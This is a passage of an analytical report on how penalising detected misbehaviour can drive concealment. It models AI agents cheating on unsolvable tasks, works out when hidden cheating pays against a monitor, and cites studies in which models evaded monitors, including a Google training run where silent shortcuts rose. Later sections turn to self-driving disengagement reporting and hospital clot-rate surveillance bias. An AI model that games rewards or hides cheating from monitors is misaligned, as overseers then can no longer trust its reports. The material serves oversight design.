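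A developer also has more power than an ordinary rater because it decides what its model gets rewarded for. A marketplace, by comparison, can't stop add-on makers from wanting customers.

### Four responses to a task

In Hochberg's mathematical model, an AI agent faces a series of tasks, some of which have no legitimate solution. Such tasks are common in practice. The benchmark that OpenAI's models were attempting when they broke into Hugging Face had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

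The agent can respond to each task in four ways:

- Honest work earns 1 on a solvable task, minus the cost of the effort, e. On an unsolvable task the agent gives up, which earns and costs nothing.
- Open cheating earns 1 if the developer lets the reward stand, minus the cost of cheating, k.
- Concealed cheating earns the same but has an extra cost, c.
- Reporting that the task can't be solved earns nothing unless the developer decides to pay for it.

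All the costs are in units of the reward. The monitor catches open cheating with probability d<sub>O</sub> and concealed cheating with a lower probability, d<sub>K</sub>. If detection has no consequences, concealment is a waste of effort and open cheating pays c more. If the developer withholds the reward from any cheating the monitor catches, the average payoffs become

open cheating: 1 − d<sub>O</sub> − k

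concealed cheating: 1 − d<sub>K</sub> − c − k.

Concealed cheating therefore pays more than open cheating when

d<sub>O</sub> − d<sub>K</sub> > c.

The disadvantage of cheating applies equally to both kinds, so it does not affect the comparison. Concealment is favoured whenever the penalty it avoids is larger than the effort it takes.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for cheating, minus 0.05 for any cheating and another 0.1 if it conceals the cheating. Without a penalty, its net reward is 0.95 for open cheating and 0.85 for concealed cheating. Now suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating, with a penalty of 1 each time. The expected net reward falls to 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 for open cheating, but only to 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55 for concealed cheating.

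### Where the penalty works and where it doesn't

Whether a return of 0.55 is enough to make the agent cheat depends on its alternatives. If working honestly lowers its return by 0.1, the agent gets 0.9 on a task it can solve. Open cheating returned more than that before the penalty, so the penalty has done some good by making honest work the agent's best choice when it knows it can solve the task.

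On a task known to be unsolvable, honest work earns no reward and concealed cheating is the best strategy. A penalty alone would prevent this only if the monitor caught more than 1 − c − k, or 85 percent, of concealed cheating. As in the incentive formula from the first section, hiding is worthwhile when the chance of discovery is low.

The agent often can't tell whether a task is solvable. Hochberg uses w for the probability that it is unsolvable, which the agent has learned from similar tasks. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.9(1 − w), and concealed cheating earns more once w is above about 0.39. The penalty therefore leads the agent back to honest work on tasks it is fairly sure it can solve, but encourages it to conceal cheating on the rest.

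Several monitors together can catch more concealed cheating than one monitor can. If each catches 30 percent independently of the others, five catch 83 percent and six catch 88 percent, so the developer in the example needs six. But monitors often miss the same cheating. If more than 15 percent of concealed cheating is invisible to all of them, no number of monitors is enough.

A heavier penalty can also work in theory. If a model caught cheating loses its reward and receives an added penalty, that penalty must be more than 0.55 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.8 times the reward, to give concealed cheating a lower expected reward than giving up. If the monitor also wrongly flags 10 percent of honest attempts, giving up becomes risky too, and the added penalty must be more than 2.75 times the reward. If the monitor flags honest attempts as often as concealed cheating, no penalty can deter concealment. A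 penalty that fails to deter concealment still makes open cheating even less attractive compared with concealed cheating. The developer also can't work out from the monitor's results how large the penalty must be, because that depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

A much lighter penalty keeps cheating in the open, where the monitor sees 90 percent of it. If the developer penalises only one in ten detections, open cheating yields a reward of 0.86 and concealed cheating yields 0.82. This resembles a deduction limit and has the same weakness, because honest work yields more than cheating only if the agent is at least 96 percent sure it can solve the task. If the developer penalises more than about one detection in six, concealed cheating again yields more than open cheating.

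### When detections fall

The developer may think the penalty has worked, because the monitor reports less cheating. Hochberg gives an example with a weaker monitor, which catches 90 percent of open cheating and 10 percent of concealed cheating. After the penalty begins, the share of attempts it flags falls from 29 percent to 3 percent. But the agent is still cheating on every unsolvable task, and those tasks make up 30 percent of the total.

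The improvement can also be real for a while, because concealed cheating is rare at first and takes time to spread. In one set of simulations where the agent could not tell which tasks were solvable, honest work became nearly universal after the penalty, but concealed cheating later took over.

To tell whether cheating has stopped or is only being concealed, Hochberg proposes a second monitor that the developer never uses to train a model or choose between versions. In the example, this monitor catches 60 percent of concealed cheating, so it flags 18 percent of attempts while the first flags 3 percent. If cheating had stopped, both would flag almost none. Running both monitors on about 50 attempts would usually be enough to detect this gap. If the second monitor caught only 30 percent of concealed cheating, it would take about 175 attempts.

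The second monitor plays a similar role to an independent profile of an add-on, and it can fail in similar ways. Two monitors with the same blind spot will agree while cheating continues. They can also disagree when nothing is concealed, for example because one wrongly flags honest attempts more often. Hochberg therefore says that developers must measure both monitors' error rates before drawing conclusions from a gap between their results.

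### Three remedies

Hochberg compares a penalty alone with two alternatives. In one, the developer removes the reward for all cheating, whether or not a monitor detects it. In the other, the developer keeps the penalty but also rewards the agent for correctly reporting that a task can't be solved. The table shows the average payoffs in the running example. The last column shows the payoffs when a report earns 0.8 and the developer checks half of all reports, giving no reward for those it finds false.

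| Response | No penalty | Penalty alone | No reward for cheating | Penalty and paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Honest work, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| Report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

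Removing the reward for cheating is the best of the three options where it is possible. Hiding cheating that earns nothing only takes extra effort, so training never reinforces concealment. For the coding model, the developer could make the test files impossible to edit, score programs on extra tests the model never sees, and remove unsolvable tasks. Anthropic said in September that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also added a pre-release test in which the task has no solution within the permitted scope.

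However, a developer can repair only the flaws it knows about. If it finds them through its monitors, the flaws that remain will be those the monitors don't detect, so repairs can also favour hidden cheating. Cheating may also fade slowly, because in the example a failed attempt scores only 0.05 less than giving up. Dropping the penalty could also reduce performance somewhat. Hochberg cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which, early in training, a model penalised by a monitor was more capable than one trained without the penalty.

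### The price of an honest report

Rewarding reports is similar to giving an add-on maker credit for declaring a capability. On a task known to be unsolvable, the developer must set the reward for an honest report above 0.55, the reward for concealed cheating, so that the agent does better by reporting.

Such a large payment could encourage the agent to report tasks it could have solved, so the developer needs to check some reports. Checking makes honest reports less valuable when the agent is unsure. Suppose the agent thinks a task is equally likely to be solvable or unsolvable, and the developer checks half of all reports. Half of the agent's reports are wrong and the developer catches half of those, so the agent is paid for 75 percent of its reports. For a payment r, a report earns 0.75r on average, which exceeds 0.55 only if r is more than about 0.73.

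In the next table, the reward stays at 0.8 and the share of reports the developer checks varies. The percentages are the agent's estimates of the chance that a task is unsolvable.

| Reports checked | Agent works honestly | Agent conceals cheating | Agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 11% | Never | Above 11% |
| Half | Below 38% | Never | Above 38% |
| Three quarters | Below 39% | 39% to 58% | Above 58% |
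| All | Below 39% | 39% to 69% | Above 69% |

If the developer checks none of the agent's reports, the agent gives up on many tasks it could probably have solved. Checking half the reports mostly fixes this. If the developer checks more, the agent starts concealing its cheating again, because the developer treats an honest mistake like a false report, so an uncertain agent does better by cheating. The best rate here is about 51 percent, but a real developer couldn't calculate it without knowing how much concealed cheating its monitor misses.

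Even at the best rate, the agent reports every task it seriously doubts it can solve, including some it could. Hochberg simulated this with a small neural network. Given a fairly clear signal of whether a task was solvable, the network wrongly reported 6 percent of the solvable tasks. It reported 43 percent of them with a less reliable signal and all of them with no signal.

The order in which the penalty and the reward for reporting are introduced also matters. When both were introduced together, the network was still mostly concealing its cheating on unsolvable tasks at the end of training in 50 of 100 simulations. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, this happened in all 50 simulations. The cause is probably that the same network handles both solvable and unsolvable tasks. Reporting a solvable task earns less than solving it, so training on solvable tasks makes the network less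 likely to report anything. Concealed cheating then becomes established on unsolvable tasks before reporting can spread. When the reward was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 simulations ended with honest reports. A developer that plans to use both should therefore introduce the reward first.

OpenAI is already trying a version of this remedy. According to Hochberg, the company is changing how it scores its models to also reward them for pointing out that a task is broken, asking what the task means, or stopping without doing harm.

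### How well the theory fits experiments

Hochberg's results follow from the assumptions, but nobody has measured the detection rates and costs in the training of a real language model. Hochberg reviewed nine earlier experiments in which researchers trained or selected a system against misbehaviour they had detected. In three, the misbehaviour continued but became harder to detect. In the other six, the outcome depended on conditions such as how long training lasted or how accurate the monitor was. In one of these, models trained against a less accurate lie detector deceived in more than 85 percent of their responses, while models trained against a more accurate one answered honestly.

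*HACKTRACE* (2026) also suggests that accuracy matters a great deal. It compares two penalties during extended training on coding problems. Under a penalty from the paper's own monitor, which learns from the model's behaviour, the cheating rate fell to zero and 21.3 percent of attempts passed honestly. Under a penalty based on self-reports, the cheating rate was 50.9 percent and 12.5 percent of attempts passed honestly. But when the researchers halved the weight of the penalty, the behaviour-based monitor did worse than the one based on self-reports.

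Some penalties only partly work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties as it detects new bad habits during training. Some habits became much rarer once penalised, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end.

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs from Taufeeque and colleagues' *The Obfuscation Atlas*. The models in those runs earned a reward for passing a visible test and lost some of it if a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. The researchers also had extra tests that the models earned no reward for passing. A model that often passes the visible test but fails the extra ones may be cheating or just making mistakes.

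The results are evidence against the simplest version of the worry. The table shows how often the gap between the two pass rates exceeded 30 percentage points. It includes 29 runs without a penalty, which Hochberg used for comparison.

| Strength of penalty | Runs with a large gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

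Stronger penalties were associated with fewer suspicious results, so they probably reduced cheating overall. But a low deception score from the detector was a poor guide to behaviour. Of the 119 runs with low scores, 75 had a gap of more than 10 points. A developer could therefore be right to use a penalty even though the resulting score is unreliable.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any product.

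According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, measured by how often the reasoning used words related to hacking. But signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

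Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and the total then rose by 26 percent. Of the 126 shortcuts at the end, about 46 would be silent and 80 would not. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while shortcuts with some mention would have fallen by only about 10 percent, from 89 to 80. Hacking-related words fell much more than that, which probably means the model mostly wrote less about its shortcuts rather than taking fewer of them. Someone who monitored only those words would have concluded that training was going well.

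This is some of the best evidence so far that a penalty can make declarations less honest, because Google could compare the result with a similar run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. If greater skill or a general drift towards shorter explanations had caused the decline, mentions would probably have fallen there too. Google concluded that the pressure on the reasoning was the cause.

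The case supports Hochberg's general claim that penalising what a monitor can see may leave the behaviour in place and make it less visible. It doesn't test the more specific predictions, because Google's figures don't separate solvable from unsolvable tasks or estimate how much concealment hindered the model and how often a monitor would have caught it. One small run also can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. The figures don't show that the model meant to hide anything, since it still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end and had left some unmentioned from the start.

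Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI has a similar policy for a similar reason. According to Hochberg, training samples that OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag keep their rewards. Both companies in effect prevent a model's disclosures from affecting its reward, much as a rater keeps disclosure out of a risk rating by scoring transparency separately. The drawback is that some misbehaviour they know about goes unpunished, at least until they can fix the task that rewarded it.

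Readable reasoning also helps testers judge whether a low score reflects a model's real ability. The 2026 system cards report mixed findings on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in capability tests. Anthropic found no instances in its monitoring, but OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that monitoring could miss some.

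## Self-driving cars in California: disengagement counts used as a ranking

A developer can drop a score that it finds is teaching a model to hide things, but a regulator that publishes companies' declarations has less control, because anyone can turn the figures into a ranking. For about a decade, until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when automated driving ended because the system had failed or the test driver needed to take over. The DMV didn't grade the companies, but journalists, campaigners and researchers compared them, often by dividing each company's miles by its disengagements.

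### What companies had to report

The former rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered disengagements in a car with a test driver when the technology detected a failure or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take control immediately. Each company filed a yearly summary that gave the type of road, the circumstances of each disengagement and who had initiated it. The company also reported how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

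A detected failure leaves little room for interpretation, but the company had to judge whether safety required a takeover. Even the DMV has described the old rule much more broadly than its text does. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, it says companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

The requirement applied only to testing. A 2024 bill, California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have extended it to cars in commercial service.

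### From safety log to league table

The counts became public during an argument over whether self-driving cars should be required to have a licensed driver behind the wheel. Consumer Watchdog cited them in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* as evidence that the cars still needed one.

Disengagement counts made companies easy to compare, and investors had few other public figures for judging rival systems. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) compared four companies over two years of testing. Waymo and Cruise had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles, Pony AI had 0.2 and Zoox had 0.6.

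A company's rank could change abruptly. The Chinese company Baidu reported about one disengagement every 206 miles for 2018. In its filing for 2019, it reported six in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000, and news stories put it ahead of Waymo. Chance can't explain a nearly ninetyfold improvement, even though six events is a small number. Better software, easier roads and narrower counting could all have contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each did.

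People still use disengagement counts to rank companies. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) tabulates companies by miles per disengagement and infers from Waymo's rate of one every 60,000 miles that a potential accident would occur every 750,000 to 3 million miles. That assumes that between one in 12.5 and one in 50 disengagements would have ended in an accident. The true fraction depends heavily on how cautious the test drivers are, which the count doesn't measure.

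### One car with three scores

In a made-up example, a car drives 10,000 miles in autonomous mode, and the automated driving ends 100 times:

- The system detects its own failure 2 times.
- The driver prevents a probable crash 6 times.
- The driver takes over as a precaution 12 times, and a later simulation shows that the car would have coped.
- The driver switches the system off for routine reasons, such as the end of a shift, 80 times.

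| What the company counts | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, and takeovers that hindsight shows were necessary | 8 | 1,250 |
| Failures, and takeovers the driver thought necessary at the time | 20 | 500 |
| Any deactivation | 100 | 100 |

The first two readings fit the wording of the old rule, so a company could multiply its score by 2.5 without changing the car. The third follows the DMV's later description. A company that adopted that reading out of caution would look more than twelve times worse than one that used hindsight.

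Actual practice varied in much the same way. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), which describes software that Nvidia's test crews use, treats any driver interference with lane keeping or cruise control as a disengagement. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some manufacturers left out manual disengagements they considered unnecessary. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that some reported disengagements came from planned tests in which engineers introduced faults. The DMV didn't supply standard categories of cause, so researchers studying the reports also classified the causes differently.

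Waymo openly used two definitions of "disengagement". In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), it applied the word to any event that ended automated driving, and explained that some California rules used it more narrowly. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. Such simulations are a good way to learn from a takeover, but they could also give a company grounds for excluding one from its count, and outsiders couldn't easily check the simulator.

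### Easy roads and short tests

Even with one definition, the ranking can put the worse car first. In the next example, car A does better than car B on both city streets and freeways, but most of car A's testing is in the city.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement in the city | 500 | 400 |
| Miles per disengagement on freeways | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of miles driven in the city | 90% | 10% |
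| Miles per disengagement overall | about 550 | about 2,760 |

Car B's overall score is five times better. A reader of the California reports couldn't correct for this, because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove. The rule did require monthly mileage for each car, so *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) goes too far in saying that the reports didn't show whether five disengagements had occurred over 10 miles or 10,000.

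The amount of testing also matters. If a car's true rate is one disengagement every 500 miles, a company that tests it for 1,000 miles has about a 14 percent chance of recording none, which makes the car look perfect, while a company that tests it for 100,000 miles will record about 200.

The ranking could also have directly reduced safety, because a company can easily lower its count by having test drivers wait longer before taking over. There is no evidence that any company told its drivers to do this, but a public measure of a test programme shouldn't reward it.

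### Why California changed the rules

In January 2020, Kyle Vogt, then president of Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a self-driving car is ready for commercial use. When the DMV later proposed collecting more data, the carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), objected that the requirements were burdensome, particularly those on disengagement history, and that some were "open to multiple interpretations".

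The DMV came round to the industry's view. It concluded that disengagement reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights", because drivers often switch the system off for voluntary or routine reasons. It announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies got 120 days from the effective date to begin filing monthly reports during testing on four subjects:

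- System failures that lead a test driver to take over. A failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.
- Immobilisations of cars operating without a driver.
- Hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.
- Miles driven in autonomous mode.

Reporting hard braking is the biggest improvement, because the car's own instruments can measure it. A company must report an event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The DMV narrowed its original proposal partly because too many reports of harmless braking could mislead the public about safety.

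The definition of a system failure still leaves companies some discretion. In the earlier example, the two failures the system detected would clearly count. The six probable crashes might not, if the equipment was working normally and the software misjudged the traffic. The car's score could therefore range from 1,250 to 5,000 miles per failure. A company that wants to expand driverless testing must also submit its failures from the previous year with its application, so a high count may now affect its permit as well as its reputation.

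The new reports give the coordinates of each failure, so the DMV can work out the type of road. But the DMV's explanation describes mileage totals by permit type, not by road type. Without mileage for each type of road, car B would still look better than car A.

### Tesla's software and the reporting threshold

Tesla kept most of its software outside the disengagement rule by classifying it as driver assistance. The engineering body SAE International divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road constantly. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the DMV likewise reserved the term "automated driving system feature" for Levels 3 to 5.

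In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla's lawyers said that both Autopilot and the more advanced Full Self-Driving package were Level 2. They said the version then in testing on city streets couldn't recognise or respond to everything it might meet, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, so the driver remained responsible. The DMV initially accepted this. Ahn (2021), a DMV attorney, later released notes of a March 2021 meeting with Tesla. According to the notes, a Tesla engineer acknowledged that chief executive Elon Musk's public prediction of full autonomy by the end of the year didn't match the state of the engineering.

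In January 2022, the DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering its classification of Tesla's FSD beta, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. According to techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*, a different classification could have required Tesla to report every crash, however minor, and how often drivers had to take over.

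Tesla's classification is reasonable given the wording of the levels, and critics agreed with it. The Center for Auto Safety (2019), a consumer group, had told the DMV that Autopilot was capable only of Level 2 and that its name suggested more. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* later announced the DMV's decision that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading descriptions of what the agency called driver assistance features.

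Tesla therefore made more modest claims about its software to the regulator than to customers. Both sets of claims suited the company, but only those made to customers have been found misleading. A car's automation level depends partly on what the manufacturer tells the driver to do. If two cars handled the same streets equally well but one manufacturer required constant supervision, that car would be Level 2 and its manufacturer would file no disengagement reports.

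The 2026 rules make the DMV less dependent on a manufacturer's description of its vehicle. The DMV may consider the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media sources when deciding whether the vehicle counts as autonomous. This resembles an independent profile, though demonstrations and news stories are much weaker evidence than a direct examination of the software.

### Federal reports and cars that detect their own crashes

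Federal crash figures have a related problem. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required the companies it names to report certain crashes in which automated driving or Level 2 assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Crash | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
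|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Lesser crash with property damage, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something | By the 15th of the following month | No report |

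In May 2026, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA said it would keep the order in its current form and asked for a three-year extension of its authority to collect the reports.

The deadlines start when the company learns of a crash. If a car has a good data link, its maker can learn almost at once that an airbag has deployed, but the maker of a simpler car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone. The agency also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so the totals can't be compared as rates.

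NHTSA's forecasts suggest that crash reporting may be uneven. The agency expects up to about 3,700 initial reports a year of Level 2 crashes and about 2,800 five-day reports of automated-driving crashes, even though millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems and self-driving cars are still mostly in company fleets. The counts are this close partly because companies must also report tow-away crashes for automated cars, and these cars may each drive more miles with the system on. But companies also monitor their fleets' crashes closely, while manufacturers may never learn of many crashes of privately owned Level 2 cars.

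Consumer Reports (2026) recounts how Ford learned of two fatal crashes involving its BlueCruise system. Ford found out about the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and about the second, in Philadelphia, from National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators a month after it happened. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but the NTSB found that the data didn't include direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment.

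This is the problem Polinsky and Shavell identified, that a duty to disclose gives a company a reason not to find out. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require reports from any manufacturer that has the technical ability to detect a crash. The NTSB would go further and require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. NHTSA considered comments on what counts as notice and kept its definition. Nothing in the Ford case shows that Ford left out crash data to keep its count low. The investigators found that Ford had never designed the programme for federal reporting, which is consistent with ordinary neglect.

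Companies can also limit what the public learns about the crashes they report. They can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the written description, the software version, and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. Consumer Reports thinks details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret.

### Did the ranking cause under-declaration?

The ranking gave companies a reason to count fewer disengagements, and some did leave out takeovers that others would have reported. But the rule only required companies to report takeovers needed for safety, so a company that left out unnecessary ones may have been following it. Honest differences in how companies defined a disengagement could explain most of the known variation.

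The industry's opposition to the disengagement count doesn't reveal its motive, because a company might have wanted the count abolished either out of embarrassment at its ranking or because it thought the count meaningless. The DMV agreed with the criticism, which at least shows that it wasn't just an excuse. California's rule change doesn't provide a useful test either. The DMV replaced the count entirely, so nobody can compare how companies reported the same events before and after the ranking lost its importance.

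A better test would compare a company's internal logs with its filings over several years. If the company began leaving precautionary takeovers out of its filings soon after the press ranked it poorly, and its instructions to test drivers hadn't changed, the ranking would be a likely cause. Baidu would be a good case to test because its numbers improved suddenly, though the improvement may have an innocent explanation.

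Tesla's classification of its customers' cars had a much larger effect than any choice about individual takeovers, because it kept a whole category of driving out of the reports. But it is weak evidence about how the ranking affected disclosure. If the DMV had treated these cars as autonomous test vehicles, Tesla would also have needed permits and drivers who met the state's qualification and training requirements. These requirements would have threatened the product itself, so a poor ranking was probably a minor concern.

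### What better rates and definitions would fix

Traffic statisticians adjust for exposure, by which they mean the amount and type of driving. An analyst could calculate how the two cars in the earlier example would perform if each drove half its miles in the city and half on freeways. Car A would average about 950 miles per disengagement and car B about 760, so car A, the better car, would rank first. To do this, regulators would need mileage for each type of road, and ideally for different weather and times of day. Small test programmes would also need a margin of error beside their scores.

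A common definition would remove the difference between 500 and 1,250 miles for the same car, but it probably wouldn't be enough, because companies could still disagree about what safety required. A regulator could send all companies the same recordings of takeovers, ask which ones they would report, and publish how often they agreed. It could also rely more on events that instruments can measure, as California now does with hard braking.

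Neither change helps with events a company never detects. Suppose two manufacturers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes in 100 million miles, but one manufacturer learns of 90 and the other learns of 30. Their reported rates are 0.9 and 0.3 crashes per million miles, so the manufacturer that knows less about its cars looks three times safer. Hospital ratings are distorted in the same way. Correcting this would take something like the NTSB's proposal, which would require every manufacturer to detect crashes. Until then, raters should give a manufacturer with poor data links no credit for a low crash count.

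## Hospitals and airlines: ratings that punish detection and reports that earn immunity

A hospital that searches hard for complications finds more of them, just as a carmaker with a good data link learns of more crashes. Researchers have measured this effect for blood clots after surgery. A clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg, can break loose, block an artery in the lung and may kill the patient. Hospitals lower the risk with blood-thinning drugs or compression devices, and they find most clots by scanning. The official clot rate is based on diagnosis codes in hospitals' discharge records, so it usually leaves out clots that nobody scans for.

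### More scans, more clots

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, asked whether this rate reflects the quality of care or how hard hospitals look for clots. They combined public quality data on 2,838 American hospitals with information about each hospital's size and accreditations. They then examined claims from Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, for 954,926 hospital stays involving 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals in 2009 and 2010. To measure how hard each hospital looked, they counted ultrasound scans of veins, CT and MRI scans of the chest, and scans comparing air and blood flow in the lungs.

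| | Lowest quarter of hospitals by scanning | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots recorded per 1,000 patients, adjusted for risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots recorded per 100 scans | about 16 | about 8 |

The last row is a rough calculation, because the clot rates are adjusted for risk and some patients have several scans, but it helps to explain the gap. The hospitals that scanned most found about half as many clots per scan as the others, which suggests that they also scanned patients whom other hospitals would not have scanned. If they had only had sicker patients, and had chosen whom to scan in the same way, they should have found about as many clots per scan as the others.

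Hospitals with better prevention could also score worse. The quarter of hospitals with the most signs of quality, such as accreditations and large size, followed clot-prevention guidelines for 95.5 percent of patients, compared with 93.3 percent in the lowest quarter. But they recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 4.8. This result is weaker than the one about scanning because these are indirect signs of good care, large hospitals may have sicker patients than the adjustment allows for, and a difference of two percentage points in prevention wouldn't stop many clots.

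### Two hospitals with the same number of clots

Surveillance bias occurs when a recorded rate depends on how hard people look. Suppose two hospitals each operate on 10,000 patients, and 150 at each develop a clot. One hospital checks carefully and finds 90 percent of its clots, while the other finds a third.

| | True clots | Share found | Recorded per 1,000 patients | Clots missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
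| Less careful hospital | 150 | One third | 5.0 | 100 |
| Careful hospital | 150 | 90% | 13.5 | 15 |
| Careful hospital, after preventing a fifth of its clots | 120 | 90% | 10.8 | 12 |
| Careful hospital, after scanning less | 150 | 60% | 9.0 | 60 |

The first two rates match those of the lowest and highest quarters in the study, so differences in detection could in principle account for the whole gap. The careful hospital would have to prevent 63 percent of its clots to match the other hospital's rate. Scanning less would improve its score more than preventing a fifth of its clots would, but the hospital would then miss four times as many clots.

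Both hospitals record everything they know, so a penalty for false declarations would change nothing. A duty to disclose is already in force. The rating penalises hospitals for finding out, the problem Polinsky and Shavell described for firms that test their products.

### How much of the gap is real?

Some of the difference between hospitals probably reflects real differences in how many clots occur. *Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (2015) examined 25,975 surgical patients at 79 US veterans' hospitals. Hospitals that scanned more again recorded more clots during the stay, though the correlation was modest (0.33). Hospitals with more clots during the stay also had more between discharge and the 30th day after surgery, which there would be little reason to expect if scanning alone explained the high rates. Seeing many clots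 may also lead doctors to scan more, which could explain part of the correlation between scans and clots.

The same study raises doubts about the value of the extra scans. Finding and treating more clots early should reduce the number of patients with clots after discharge, but hospitals that scanned more did not have fewer such patients. Some of the additional clots they found may have been harmless. This evidence is weak, however, because only 114 patients had a clot after discharge, fewer than two per hospital.

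This complicates the two-hospital example, which counts every missed clot as a harm. If many of those clots would have dissolved unnoticed, the hospital that scans less is less negligent than it looks, but it is still a mistake to rate it as safer.

### What happened to the measure

An editorial published with the 2013 study urged officials to reconsider or curtail public reporting of clot rates, according to MDedge's *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality care*. Officials kept the measure, which is one of a set of indicators from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal body. The newest version is AHRQ's *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2025).

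AHRQ's *Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2015) covered deep vein clots in general, while the 2025 version counts only proximal ones, in the larger veins from the knee upwards. Its new list of lung clots includes multiple small ones but has no code for a single small one. Both changes should reduce surveillance bias, because thorough scanning is especially likely to find small clots that cause no symptoms. The 2025 version also counts a leg clot if the hospital doesn't specify the vein. This pessimistic default rewards hospitals for recording the location of a calf clot precisely.

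Clots still affect what Medicare pays hospitals. The *Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program Fiscal Year 2026 Fact Sheet*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists six measures used to determine a financial penalty. Five concern infections, and the sixth is Medicare's version of a composite of surgical and other complications. The Virginia Department of Health (2026) reports in a notice on the fiscal 2027 rule that the programme will continue and that the worst-performing hospitals may lose 1 percent of their Medicare payments.

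The clot rate is a small part of that penalty. AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90) Patient Safety and Adverse Events Composite* (2025) combines ten complications and gives clots about 16 percent of the weight. If Medicare's version uses a similar weight and the six measures count equally, clots make up less than 3 percent of the total. A hospital that recorded 50 percent more clots than expected, and was average in everything else, would raise its composite by at most 8 percent. An increase of that size matters mainly to hospitals close to the cut-off, though public comparisons of the clot rate alone could still embarrass the others.

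### Did hospitals look less?

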